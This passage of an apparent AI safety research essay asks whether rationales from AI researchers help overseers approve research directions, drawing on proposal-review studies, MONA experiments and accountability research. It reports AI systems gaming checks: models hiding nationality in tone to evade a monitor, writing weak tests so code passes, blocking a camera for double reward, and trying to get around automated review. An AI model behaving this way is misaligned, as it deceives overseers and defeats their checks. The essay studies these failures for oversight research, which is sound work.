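A funder who chose whichever group looked more effective would have picked the AI ideas, which were rated 1.2 points higher, and ended up with projects that scored 0.7 points lower. Scores for the AI ideas clearly fell more than scores for the human ones, but with only 43 projects, the final differences between the groups could be chance. Researchers also spent somewhat less time carrying out the AI ideas, although reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects equally true to the original ideas.

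According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system started with 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Nobody had trained it to please reviewers, but the ideas that reached them had been heavily selected for looking good to a language model, and people seem to have liked many of the same features.

One such feature was a promise to do expensive work. An AI proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's outputs, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model to rate them instead, and a reviewer of the finished project complained about the lack of human evaluation. In all, researchers made this substitution for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions, so unrealistic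 promises were only a small part of the problem.

A larger part was probably that reviewers of proposals have to guess how the projects will turn out. Si and colleagues found that these reviewers often assumed the method would work and rarely examined the experimental design. Reviewers mostly noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements once there were results. In most cases, scores given before and after a project was carried out were only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, proposals that reviewers found more exciting even tended to score lower on excitement once carried out. An AI researcher trained on proposal scores would mostly learn what excites reviewers.

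Current models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they may propose better ideas, or they may be better at making weak ones attractive. Replacing the human reviewers with AI wouldn't necessarily help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI paper reviewers overemphasize technical validity and underemphasize novelty compared with experts. A gate that relied on AI reviewers might therefore reward sound but dull projects.

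### Automated review at Anthropic

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, August 2026) reports a better result for its mini-paper system, in which automated reviewers approved methods that worked. For each of the study's ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. Some of the AI researchers tried to get around the review, but none of those attempts produced a leading method.

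The review probably did little harm because approval was only a filter. A better mini-paper could help an AI researcher get permission to run an experiment, but only a better method could raise the researcher's score. The reviewers didn't score how promising a method sounded, and the system didn't train the AI researchers on the verdicts.

Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a gate based on appeal in two additional runs, where the AI researcher could pursue a method only if an AI judge found it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 in the run on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 in the run on power seeking. The effect on the models' behavior was mixed. Benchmark scores were at least as good as without the judge, but in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

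Another check in the same system shows how a search for high scores can lead to as much damage as a check allows. The check rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but it could only detect drops in instruction following of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. On five of the ten problems, the best method passed with a drop of 9.5 to 12 points. This can happen without any AI researcher intending it, because when a system tries about 150 methods per problem and keeps the highest scorer, any damage that raises the score and passes the check is likely to survive.

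All of this depended on a benchmark that showed which methods worked. Overseers choosing among projects A, B, C and D have no comparable benchmark, so their choice would depend much more on approval. The AI researchers also weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues expect that AI researchers more focused on reward could do worse things, such as tampering with the scoring.

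### But a proposal was never private

A supporter of approval gates can reply that the argument about reasoning text doesn't fit proposals. Reasoning text is valuable because it starts out candid, and training can destroy that candor. Proposals are much less candid to begin with. Human researchers write grant applications to win grants, and reviewers read them with this in mind.

This reply seems right but incomplete. It suggests that overseers should grade only the proposal, not the trace, so that they can still compare the two. Baker and colleagues mention a similar possibility for chains of thought, in which developers would supervise only one part of the text. Pressure on outputs can spread to reasoning, which complicates this approach, but researchers have had some success in reducing that spread.

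However, the reply doesn't help the proposal itself. After enough training on approvals, the AI researcher could write two convincing pages for project D whether or not D was a good project. Reviewers would still learn something from the claims they could check, but very little from the quality of the argument.

### Approval before results

Another reply is that rewarding an AI researcher for approval can make it safer than rewarding it for results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method based on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

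Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step that looks pointless or harmless but sets up a large reward later. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next, so later outcomes don't affect the step's reward.

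Suppose an AI researcher first chooses how to measure a project's success and then carries out the project. Reviewers give 3 points for choosing a sound measure and 1 point for choosing one that is easy to inflate. The project later earns 6 points on the sound measure or 10 on the inflated one. Ordinary training rewards the first choice with 3 + 6 = 9 points and the second with 1 + 10 = 11, so the AI researcher learns to choose the measure it can inflate. MONA trains the first step using only the reviewers' 3 points or 1 point, so the AI researcher learns to choose the sound measure. This works even if the reviewers don't notice the scheme, as long as they have no reason to approve of its first step.

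Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests.

The second setting is closer to a research rationale. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh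 one. The monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't signal nationality this way.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training. So a reward for good decisions can be enough to make a model hide a preference in respectable-looking text, even when nobody is punishing it for stating that preference.

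The third setting was a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The agent was more likely to block the camera when it was trained to optimize reward over more future steps.

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model would later make, the hidden signals came back. Reviewers would therefore have to approve a research project before it runs, and developers would have to keep its results out of the reward for choosing it.

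Even with MONA, the AI researcher has a reason to mislead the reviewer in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it can make this kind of deception more likely. MONA therefore protects against long schemes that reviewers don't understand, but not against a persuasive rationale for a bad project. Farquhar and colleagues argue that deception within one step is usually easier to detect than deception spread over several steps. But reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues also judged only one proposal at a time, and they still overrated the AI ideas.

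The drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn good strategies that overseers don't recognize as good. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. In Go, this would be only a disadvantage, because winning is all anyone wants from the program. In research, a strange choice that leads to a high score might be brilliant, or it might be a way of inflating the score.

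MONA's drawback is especially serious for research taste. The human reviewers ranked project D last, so MONA would train the AI researcher not to choose it. Training on outcomes develops judgment through rewards based on how projects turned out, and MONA keeps that information out of the reward. The AI researcher could still become better than its reviewers at thinking of projects, because recognizing a good plan is easier than coming up with one. But it would learn to propose only projects whose merits the reviewers could see.

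Overseers could recover some of what they lose by having a better predictor give the approval. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a prediction market or a team of researchers. A model trained on the results of other people's past projects might also work, since it wouldn't have access to this project's outcome. It might recognize that D was promising when the human reviewers didn't. But then the overseers would have to trust a predictor whose judgment they couldn't follow either, and it might approve of D for the same bad reason the AI researcher had. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem in the loan application example, where traders in a prediction market could notice the hidden signal, bet on a high reward and never tell the overseer why.

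## What can a reviewer learn from the reasons given for a direction?

Even if overseers never train an AI researcher on which rationales win approval, asking for rationales is only worthwhile if reviewers learn something from them. A chain-of-thought monitor looks for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to skip the unit tests, and researchers can often check afterwards whether the misbehavior took place. A reviewer of research directions also has to look for signs of misbehavior, since an AI researcher might pick project D for a bad motive. But the reviewer must also judge whether D is a good project, and nobody can check that until someone has done the work.

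### Judging the project and judging the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a physicist could judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its equations (output-focused evaluation). A reader who can't follow the equations could still ask who wrote the book and how carefully (process-focused evaluation).

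Most real evaluation combines checking the output with evidence about the process that produced it. People who review a colleague's paper, for example, usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do good research and not just to get past the reviewers. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get for AI systems, so more depends on checking the output. Overseers can still get some by studying how a model behaves on tasks where they can check its work, or by examining its internal activity.

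Reviewers can treat a rationale for project D as a case for the project or as evidence of why the AI researcher chose it. They can check the case's claims about earlier work, costs and experimental design, and the case can be sound even if the AI researcher came up with it after choosing D. The rationale is useful evidence of why the AI researcher chose D only if it is faithful.

Reviewers have to decide before the output they care most about, the finished research, exists. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical science, because experiments settle many disagreements. He is much less optimistic about conceptual work such as philosophy and futurism, where people can only think and argue. Project D is empirical, but its reviewers decide whether to fund it before the experiments are run, so they too are mostly thinking and arguing.

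### How often researchers agree about proposals

The TASTE benchmark gives some idea of how well people make this kind of decision in AI safety. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that human researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have motivated those proposals, added some questions of their own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions.

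Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals, spent about 18 minutes on it, and recorded their scores and confidence before and after discussing it in pairs. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two colleagues in the other pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

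| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, discussion didn't make a researcher's preferences more likely to match those of outside colleagues. It seems to have helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterward, as in 65 of the 353 comparisons. When a strongly confident researcher also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, agreement reached 83%, but there were only 18 such pairs. Baig and colleagues got enough pairs for a benchmark by also comparing proposals for different questions. The 77% agreement on the final 92 pairs therefore applies to cases where one researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it.

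Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and nobody carried out these projects to see which were better. If two reviewers each pick the better project with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% would then mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% would mean that each is right 80% of the time. Reviewers who share a misconception will agree more often than this formula predicts, so their accuracy could be considerably lower than these estimates.

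### What this means for an approval gate

With agreement this low, whether project D passes a gate would depend heavily on who reviews it. Overseers could make this less arbitrary by letting reviewers block a project only when they feel strongly after talking to a colleague. But reviewers would feel that strongly in fewer than one comparison in five, so most projects would go ahead regardless of the rationale.

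A better rationale could prevent some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work caused about a third, and clearer writing with good references would help with all three. Another 23% came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

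A rationale can reveal such differences but often can't settle them. Suppose a reviewer ranks D last because they expect the effects of training order to wash out by the end of training. An AI researcher whose judgment was trained on the outcomes of thousands of past projects may have a better-founded expectation. It can write that expectation down, but doing so gives the reviewer no new reason to believe it.

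A convincing rationale is also weaker evidence that a project is good if the AI researcher could easily have written one for a bad project. Suppose half of its candidate projects are good, and it can write a convincing rationale for 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A convincing rationale then raises the chance that a project is good from 50% to 75%. If the AI researcher becomes a better writer and can write one for 80% of the bad projects, the chance rises only to 53%.

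AI systems can already write proposals that pass as human-written. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in the selection round for the fellowship program. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues think human reviewers rate AI proposals as comparable to human ones partly because the proposals are good and partly because the reviewers have so little time.

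Replacing the human reviewers with AI models wouldn't fix this yet. Fable 5's choices matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest, and none of the other models did clearly better than chance. Some models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The five models that Baig and colleagues examined most closely usually chose the proposal they rated as more important, but those ratings had little relation to the researchers' preferences. *rTaste* cites other work in which language models judging the soundness of proposals were strongly biased toward approval.

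### Do explanations help people decide?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI researcher's rationale helps reviewers choose better projects. In the closest experiments, people see an AI system's answer with or without an explanation. A useful explanation should lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could understand the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people. The table gives percentages.

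| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | n/a |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports this for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of right and wrong answers, though much more for right ones. It doesn't really support it for the trace, which raised acceptance of right answers but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Showing arguments both for and against an answer gave the best result on wrong answers, but each figure comes from only about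 100 judgments, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

The last column is more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn an AI researcher's motives from its rationale. People found the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answers, and R1's actual traces the least helpful. Yet a different model wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they had no connection to how R1 reached its answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, although only half of all the answers were right.

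In a larger experiment, explanations didn't change the accuracy of people's predictions (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*). The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation. A neutrally worded explanation made people follow the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Extremely persuasive wording didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it suspicious.

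The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). People answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, after seeing an AI system's answers, 60% of which were right. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, better than the AI alone. The second group agreed with more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its mistakes, but still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

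The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, where people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle on their own, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation.

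One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, whereas a reader can't tell from the facts about a student whether that student will pass, however good the explanation is. A research rationale has parts of both kinds. An explanation of project D's design should help reviewers, because they can work out from the page whether the planned comparison would answer the project's question. But whether training order affects behavior much later isn't something they can check that way, so an explanation may make them more confident about it without making them more accurate.

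References may help a reviewer more than arguments do. The literature review in *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. It also mentions evidence that getting people to stop and deliberate reduces overreliance, although they like it less. Chen and colleagues already ask for at least five references in their mini-paper system, but reviewers would have to look them up to benefit.

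AI reviewers might be even easier to persuade. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings of both people and models, and the models were more sensitive to the arguments.

### Reading the researcher's account first

Reviewers may also judge work less independently when it comes with its maker's explanation. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how oversight of coding agents inside an AI company could weaken even if every safeguard worked as intended. They used safety-engineering methods that trace how small, normal variations in different parts of a system can add up.

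Carlucci and colleagues describe a problem they call "rationale-anchored review". A human reviewer reads an agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code itself, and ends up confirming that the code matches the explanation instead of working out independently what the code does. They argue that time pressure isn't the cause and that careful reviewers would do this too. But they built their model of the company from public documents and didn't measure how often reviewers are anchored or how much harm it does.

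Anchoring could be worse for research directions than for code. A reviewer of code can put the explanation aside and run the code, but a reviewer of project D has little to look at apart from what the AI researcher has written. Overseers could have someone else write a short, neutral description of each project, get reviewers to rank the projects from those descriptions, and only then show them the AI researcher's rationale. If D moves from last place to first, the reviewers can say what changed their minds, which might be a fact they hadn't known, such as a pilot result, or just how well the rationale was written.

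Carlucci and colleagues note that AI companies often monitor agents' sessions after they end, so a reviewer may approve code before the monitoring results arrive. Overseers who plan to compare D's rationale with the trace should therefore do so before they commit the computing time.

### Reading many rationales at once

A reviewer might find patterns across many traces that aren't visible in a single one, and the same seems true of written justifications. Baig and colleagues asked each model to justify each of its preferences in about 100 words. Reading these justifications, they noticed that the models kept favoring whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. A classifier attributed 42% of preferences to this habit when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when they answered different ones.

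When they then hid the question, accuracy on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points across five models. There were only 18 such pairs, but the result suggests that the justifications had revealed a real cause of the models' choices. In another test, the models saw examples of particular researchers' past scores. The models' justifications showed that they were often imitating those researchers' scoring habits instead of judging the proposals. One described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3".

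These justifications were informative under favorable conditions. The models had no reason to hide their habits, and Baig and colleagues didn't reward the models for how the justifications read. Under similar conditions, overseers might spot a habit in an AI researcher's rationales and test whether it affects the researcher's choices, as Baig and colleagues did by hiding the question.

### Measuring what rationales reveal

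Researchers could test rationales much as they test chains of thought, by asking whether a reader can predict from them which projects will fail.

*rTaste* provides much of the design. Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, they wrote down in advance what would count as a positive result and how likely it was. A separate AI system then attempted every experiment, including the ones ranked last. This matters because overseers who run only the projects they approve never find out whether they were right to reject the others.

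A fresh copy of each model also made forecasts, using only the original paper and the short written plans. It did about as well as the copy that had proposed the experiments, which had also read code or searched the literature. So there is no sign that the proposers had useful information about the likely results that the plans left out. But each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one chip, and judgment that is hard to put into words may matter more in larger projects.

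To measure what a rationale adds, researchers could give one group of readers a neutral description of each project and another group the same description plus the rationale. They could score both groups with g-mean², which multiplies the share of failures readers flag by the share of successes they clear. The table shows three hypothetical results for 100 projects, 40 of which fail.

| What readers see | Failures flagged (of 40) | Successes cleared (of 60) | Correct overall | g-mean² |
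|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 20 | 36 | 56% | 0.30 |
| Description and an informative rationale | 24 | 45 | 69% | 0.45 |
| Description and a merely persuasive rationale | 10 | 54 | 64% | 0.23 |

The persuasive rationale leads readers to approve nearly every project, which raises their overall accuracy only because most projects succeed. But they catch half as many failures, and their g-mean² falls below 0.25, the score for random guessing.

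The overseers should also decide what counts as failure, because an AI researcher that sets its own threshold can make its forecasts look good by setting it low. In *rTaste*, four proposals tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

Detecting an undisclosed aim would require a different test. Researchers could train some copies of an AI researcher to prefer projects whose results are easy to inflate, leave other copies alone, and ask readers to tell them apart. One group of readers would see only which projects each copy chose, a second would also see the rationales, and a third could read the traces. If the first group scored 0.40 and the second 0.42, the rationales would add almost nothing to what the choices revealed. Aims that researchers plant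 may be easier to spot than ones that arise in ordinary training, so a good score would be only mildly reassuring.

The reviewers could run a simpler check before spending any computing time on projects A, B, C and D. They could ask the AI researcher to write the strongest two-page case it can for each project, then have colleagues read all four and guess which project it picked. If the colleagues are right no more than one time in four, the AI researcher can argue equally well for anything on the list, and the quality of its case for D is no reason to fund D. If they are usually right, they can explain what they based their guesses on, which might be a specific claim about training order that someone can look up, or just a more enthusiastic tone.

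## What has requiring justification done to human research and judgment?

For decades, most human researchers have had to justify their projects to get funding. They write a proposal explaining why the work is worth doing, and a panel of other scientists scores it. Thousands of these projects have finished, so there is a record of what happened after reviewers accepted a rationale. No such record exists yet for AI researchers. Psychologists have also tested how having to give reasons affects people's choices.

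The evidence suggests how much reviewers know, which projects they undervalue, and whether people judge better when they are held accountable for their reasoning or for their results. None of it isolates the effect of the requirement itself. No funder seems to have randomly excused some scientists from writing proposals and compared the outcomes.

### Do review scores predict results?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each grant application to a panel of scientists in the field. NIH converts the panel's scores to percentiles, where 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2013 it funded 14% of applications.

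The blog Nintil begins its case for peer review with a 2015 study by the economists Li and Agha, which has by far the largest sample. They followed 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, comparing grants from the same panel and year. A score about 10 points worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. This held even after they controlled for the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution, so the panels weren't just rewarding famous names. The difference was larger, at 22%, for the most-cited 0.1% of papers. One economist told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

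Better scores go with more citations on average, but a score predicts little about any one project. The mean grant in the sample led to 291 citations and the median grant to 116. If citations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that mean and median, the better-scored of two grants 10 points apart will get more citations only about 53% of the time. An edge that small is easy to detect in 100,000 grants but doesn't much help a panel comparing four proposals. This calculation is rough, but it fits the findings of other researchers, who reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better in 2016 and concluded that the scores were a poor guide to productivity.

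Both analyses leave out the projects that NIH rejected, so they can't show what a project like D would have achieved. Li and Agha found a hint in the roughly 1% of funded grants that had scores worse than 50, for which NIH officials had presumably made an exception. These grants did better than their scores would suggest, so the officials seem to have had good reasons for overruling the panels. The panels also showed no sign that they could screen out projects that led to rarely cited papers, although catching weak projects is one of the main things people want from a gate.

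### Reviewers and unusual ideas

A panel could rank ordinary proposals sensibly and still undervalue strange ones. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for this at an American medical school that was about to award seed grants for endocrine disease research. They collected 150 short proposals and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact without knowing who had written them.

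To measure novelty, they had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted how many pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If 20 of them are new, the share of new pairs is about 30%. The researchers then ranked the proposals by this share.

After controlling for topic, the author's record and features of the text, the most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the work, estimated that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

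This result is less certain than it looks. Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random but couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were. Without the controls, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. They argue that the controls reveal the true penalty by removing other differences between proposals, which is possible. But the estimate uses 689 scores, at about 14 per proposal, so it covers only around 50 proposals, which is very few for a model that also adjusts for individual keywords. They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are less promising on average, because nobody measured how good the ideas really were.

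The randomized part of the experiment is more solid. Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own research, and the closest pairings scored about one point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more of a proposal's problems. The effect didn't look like rivalry, since it was about the same for senior and junior reviewers and no stronger for novel proposals. The choice of reviewer also greatly affected the rankings. If only the closest expert had scored each proposal, its rank among the 150 would have changed by 32 places on average.

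Li (2012) studied a similar question at NIH, where reviewers know more about their own specialty but may also favor it. Boudreau and colleagues describe a later version of that study, in which applicants who cited panel members were more likely to win funding. This seems to be the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found, but NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them as a group. The panels' decisions about those applicants also tracked the quality of the research more closely, so the panels that favored them were also better informed about their work.

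Li and Agha's results also seem to conflict with the novelty penalty, but they cover only funded applications. Grants with better scores produced more of the most-cited papers, and Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects applications with high potential. A panel could rank the funded applications correctly after rejecting most of the unusual ones.

### Funding people instead of projects

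Some funders ask scientists for much less justification. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses people it considers exceptional and asks for only a broad outline of their plans, in about 3,000 words. Some sample NIH applications are more than five times that length.

Nintil examines the best-known comparison of the two approaches, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011). They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. After statistical adjustments, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations, adjusted for age, than anything they had published before the appointment. Their work also used more novel keywords.

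We would expect more hits and more flops if the need to justify projects had been holding scientists back from risky work. But HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Before their appointments, they already had, on average, 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group, and by the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65. Nintil doubts that any adjustment can make up for such a large initial difference. It also corrects Azoulay and colleagues, who describe the typical NIH grant as lasting three years, when fewer than 10% are that short.

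Even if HHMI's approach did cause the extra hits, the shorter proposals may have contributed little. HHMI scientists keep their funding for a median of 16 years, the first review is lenient, and those who lose their funding get two years to wind down. Any of these would make a scientist more willing to take risks.

HHMI also holds its scientists accountable, but for their past work rather than their plans. According to Azoulay and colleagues, its second review depends much more on performance than its first.

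### When giving reasons changes the choice

Funders differ in too many ways for these studies to show what giving reasons does on its own. Psychologists have isolated that effect, although with more everyday choices. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students for their preferences among brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than students who just gave their preferences. In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analyzed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

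Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. When asked for reasons, people come up with ones that are easy to put into words, which may not be why they liked the thing. They then change their preference to fit the reasons. In their experiment, people who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it three weeks later. This result helps answer the objection that the experts might have been wrong about the jam.

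In the same way, an AI researcher that has to give reasons might switch from project D to project A just because it has more to say about A.

The jam experiment is limited evidence, though. The students were novices making choices with little at stake, and there doesn't seem to be a large direct replication. The standard for a good choice was expert opinion, which is much less stable for research proposals, as the low agreement among AI safety researchers in *TASTE* suggests. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson made the related claim that people have little or no access to their higher mental processes. Wilson admitted in 2002 that this went too far, according to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*.

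### Answering for reasons or for results

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, such as a reviewer. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when it reduces people's biases and when it has no effect or makes them worse. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and hasn't revealed its own views. People who know what the audience thinks tend to drift toward its view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend their decision.

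Professionals, like students in laboratories, can drift toward their audience's views. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff, in which accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

By these standards, the proposal for project D comes too late. If the AI researcher settles on D in its trace and only then writes two pages of motivation, it is defending a decision it has already made. If it has seen the reviewers' ranking of A, B, C, D, it also knows what they prefer. Overseers could fix both problems by announcing the requirement at the start and withholding the ranking.

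Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out. Requiring a rationale is a form of process accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review experiments that mostly favor process accountability, but they also point out blind spots in that work.

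Whether requiring justification helps may depend on the kind of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability, which means having to justify how a judgment was reached, helped when each cue counted separately, as when each extra room adds a fixed amount to a house's value. The advantage disappeared in more complex tasks, where the cues had to be read in combination. Choosing a research project is surely a task of this second kind, since a clever way of measuring something is valuable only if the data exist.

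### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the best test of the two kinds of accountability on a hard, realistic task. In a tournament from August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The tournament had 137 questions, and everyone had the same training in good forecasting practice.

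The researchers randomly divided the forecasters into three groups and judged one only on accuracy, one only on process, and one on both. Half of a forecaster's process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of that person's written rationales.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 75% chance to what happens and 25% to what doesn't scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast, and how often reading a rationale from that group led someone else to change a forecast.

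| What the forecasters answered for | Brier score of the average forecast | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.277 by putting 63% on the right answer and 0.330 by putting 59% on it. The difference is modest, though it grew during the tournament, and it was mostly between crowds. Individual forecasters in the process group were only slightly less accurate than those in the accuracy group, and on a second measure of error that difference could have been due to chance.

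The process group, who had to answer for their reasoning, wrote more persuasive rationales but made worse forecasts. That resembles the gap between AI ideas that impressed reviewers and the resulting projects. But the persuasion did no harm here. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and they gained about as much from one group's rationales as from another's. Because the process group persuaded readers more often, it passed on more useful knowledge overall.

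The third group, who were accountable for both their reasoning and their results, is the most relevant to an approval gate. Individually, they were about as accurate as people accountable only for results, though the average of their forecasts was a little less accurate. This suggests that asking for good reasons reduces accuracy only slightly if people are also accountable for results.

Chang and colleagues caution against extending this result too far. They tried only one version of process accountability, and a better one might have beaten accuracy accountability. The accuracy group also got new scores about three times a month, so it had many chances to learn. In *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), Chang's dissertation, accountability generally didn't improve people's judgment on tasks that were highly random or politically charged, and sometimes made it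 worse. Choosing among research projects also involves a lot of randomness.

### What justification is good for

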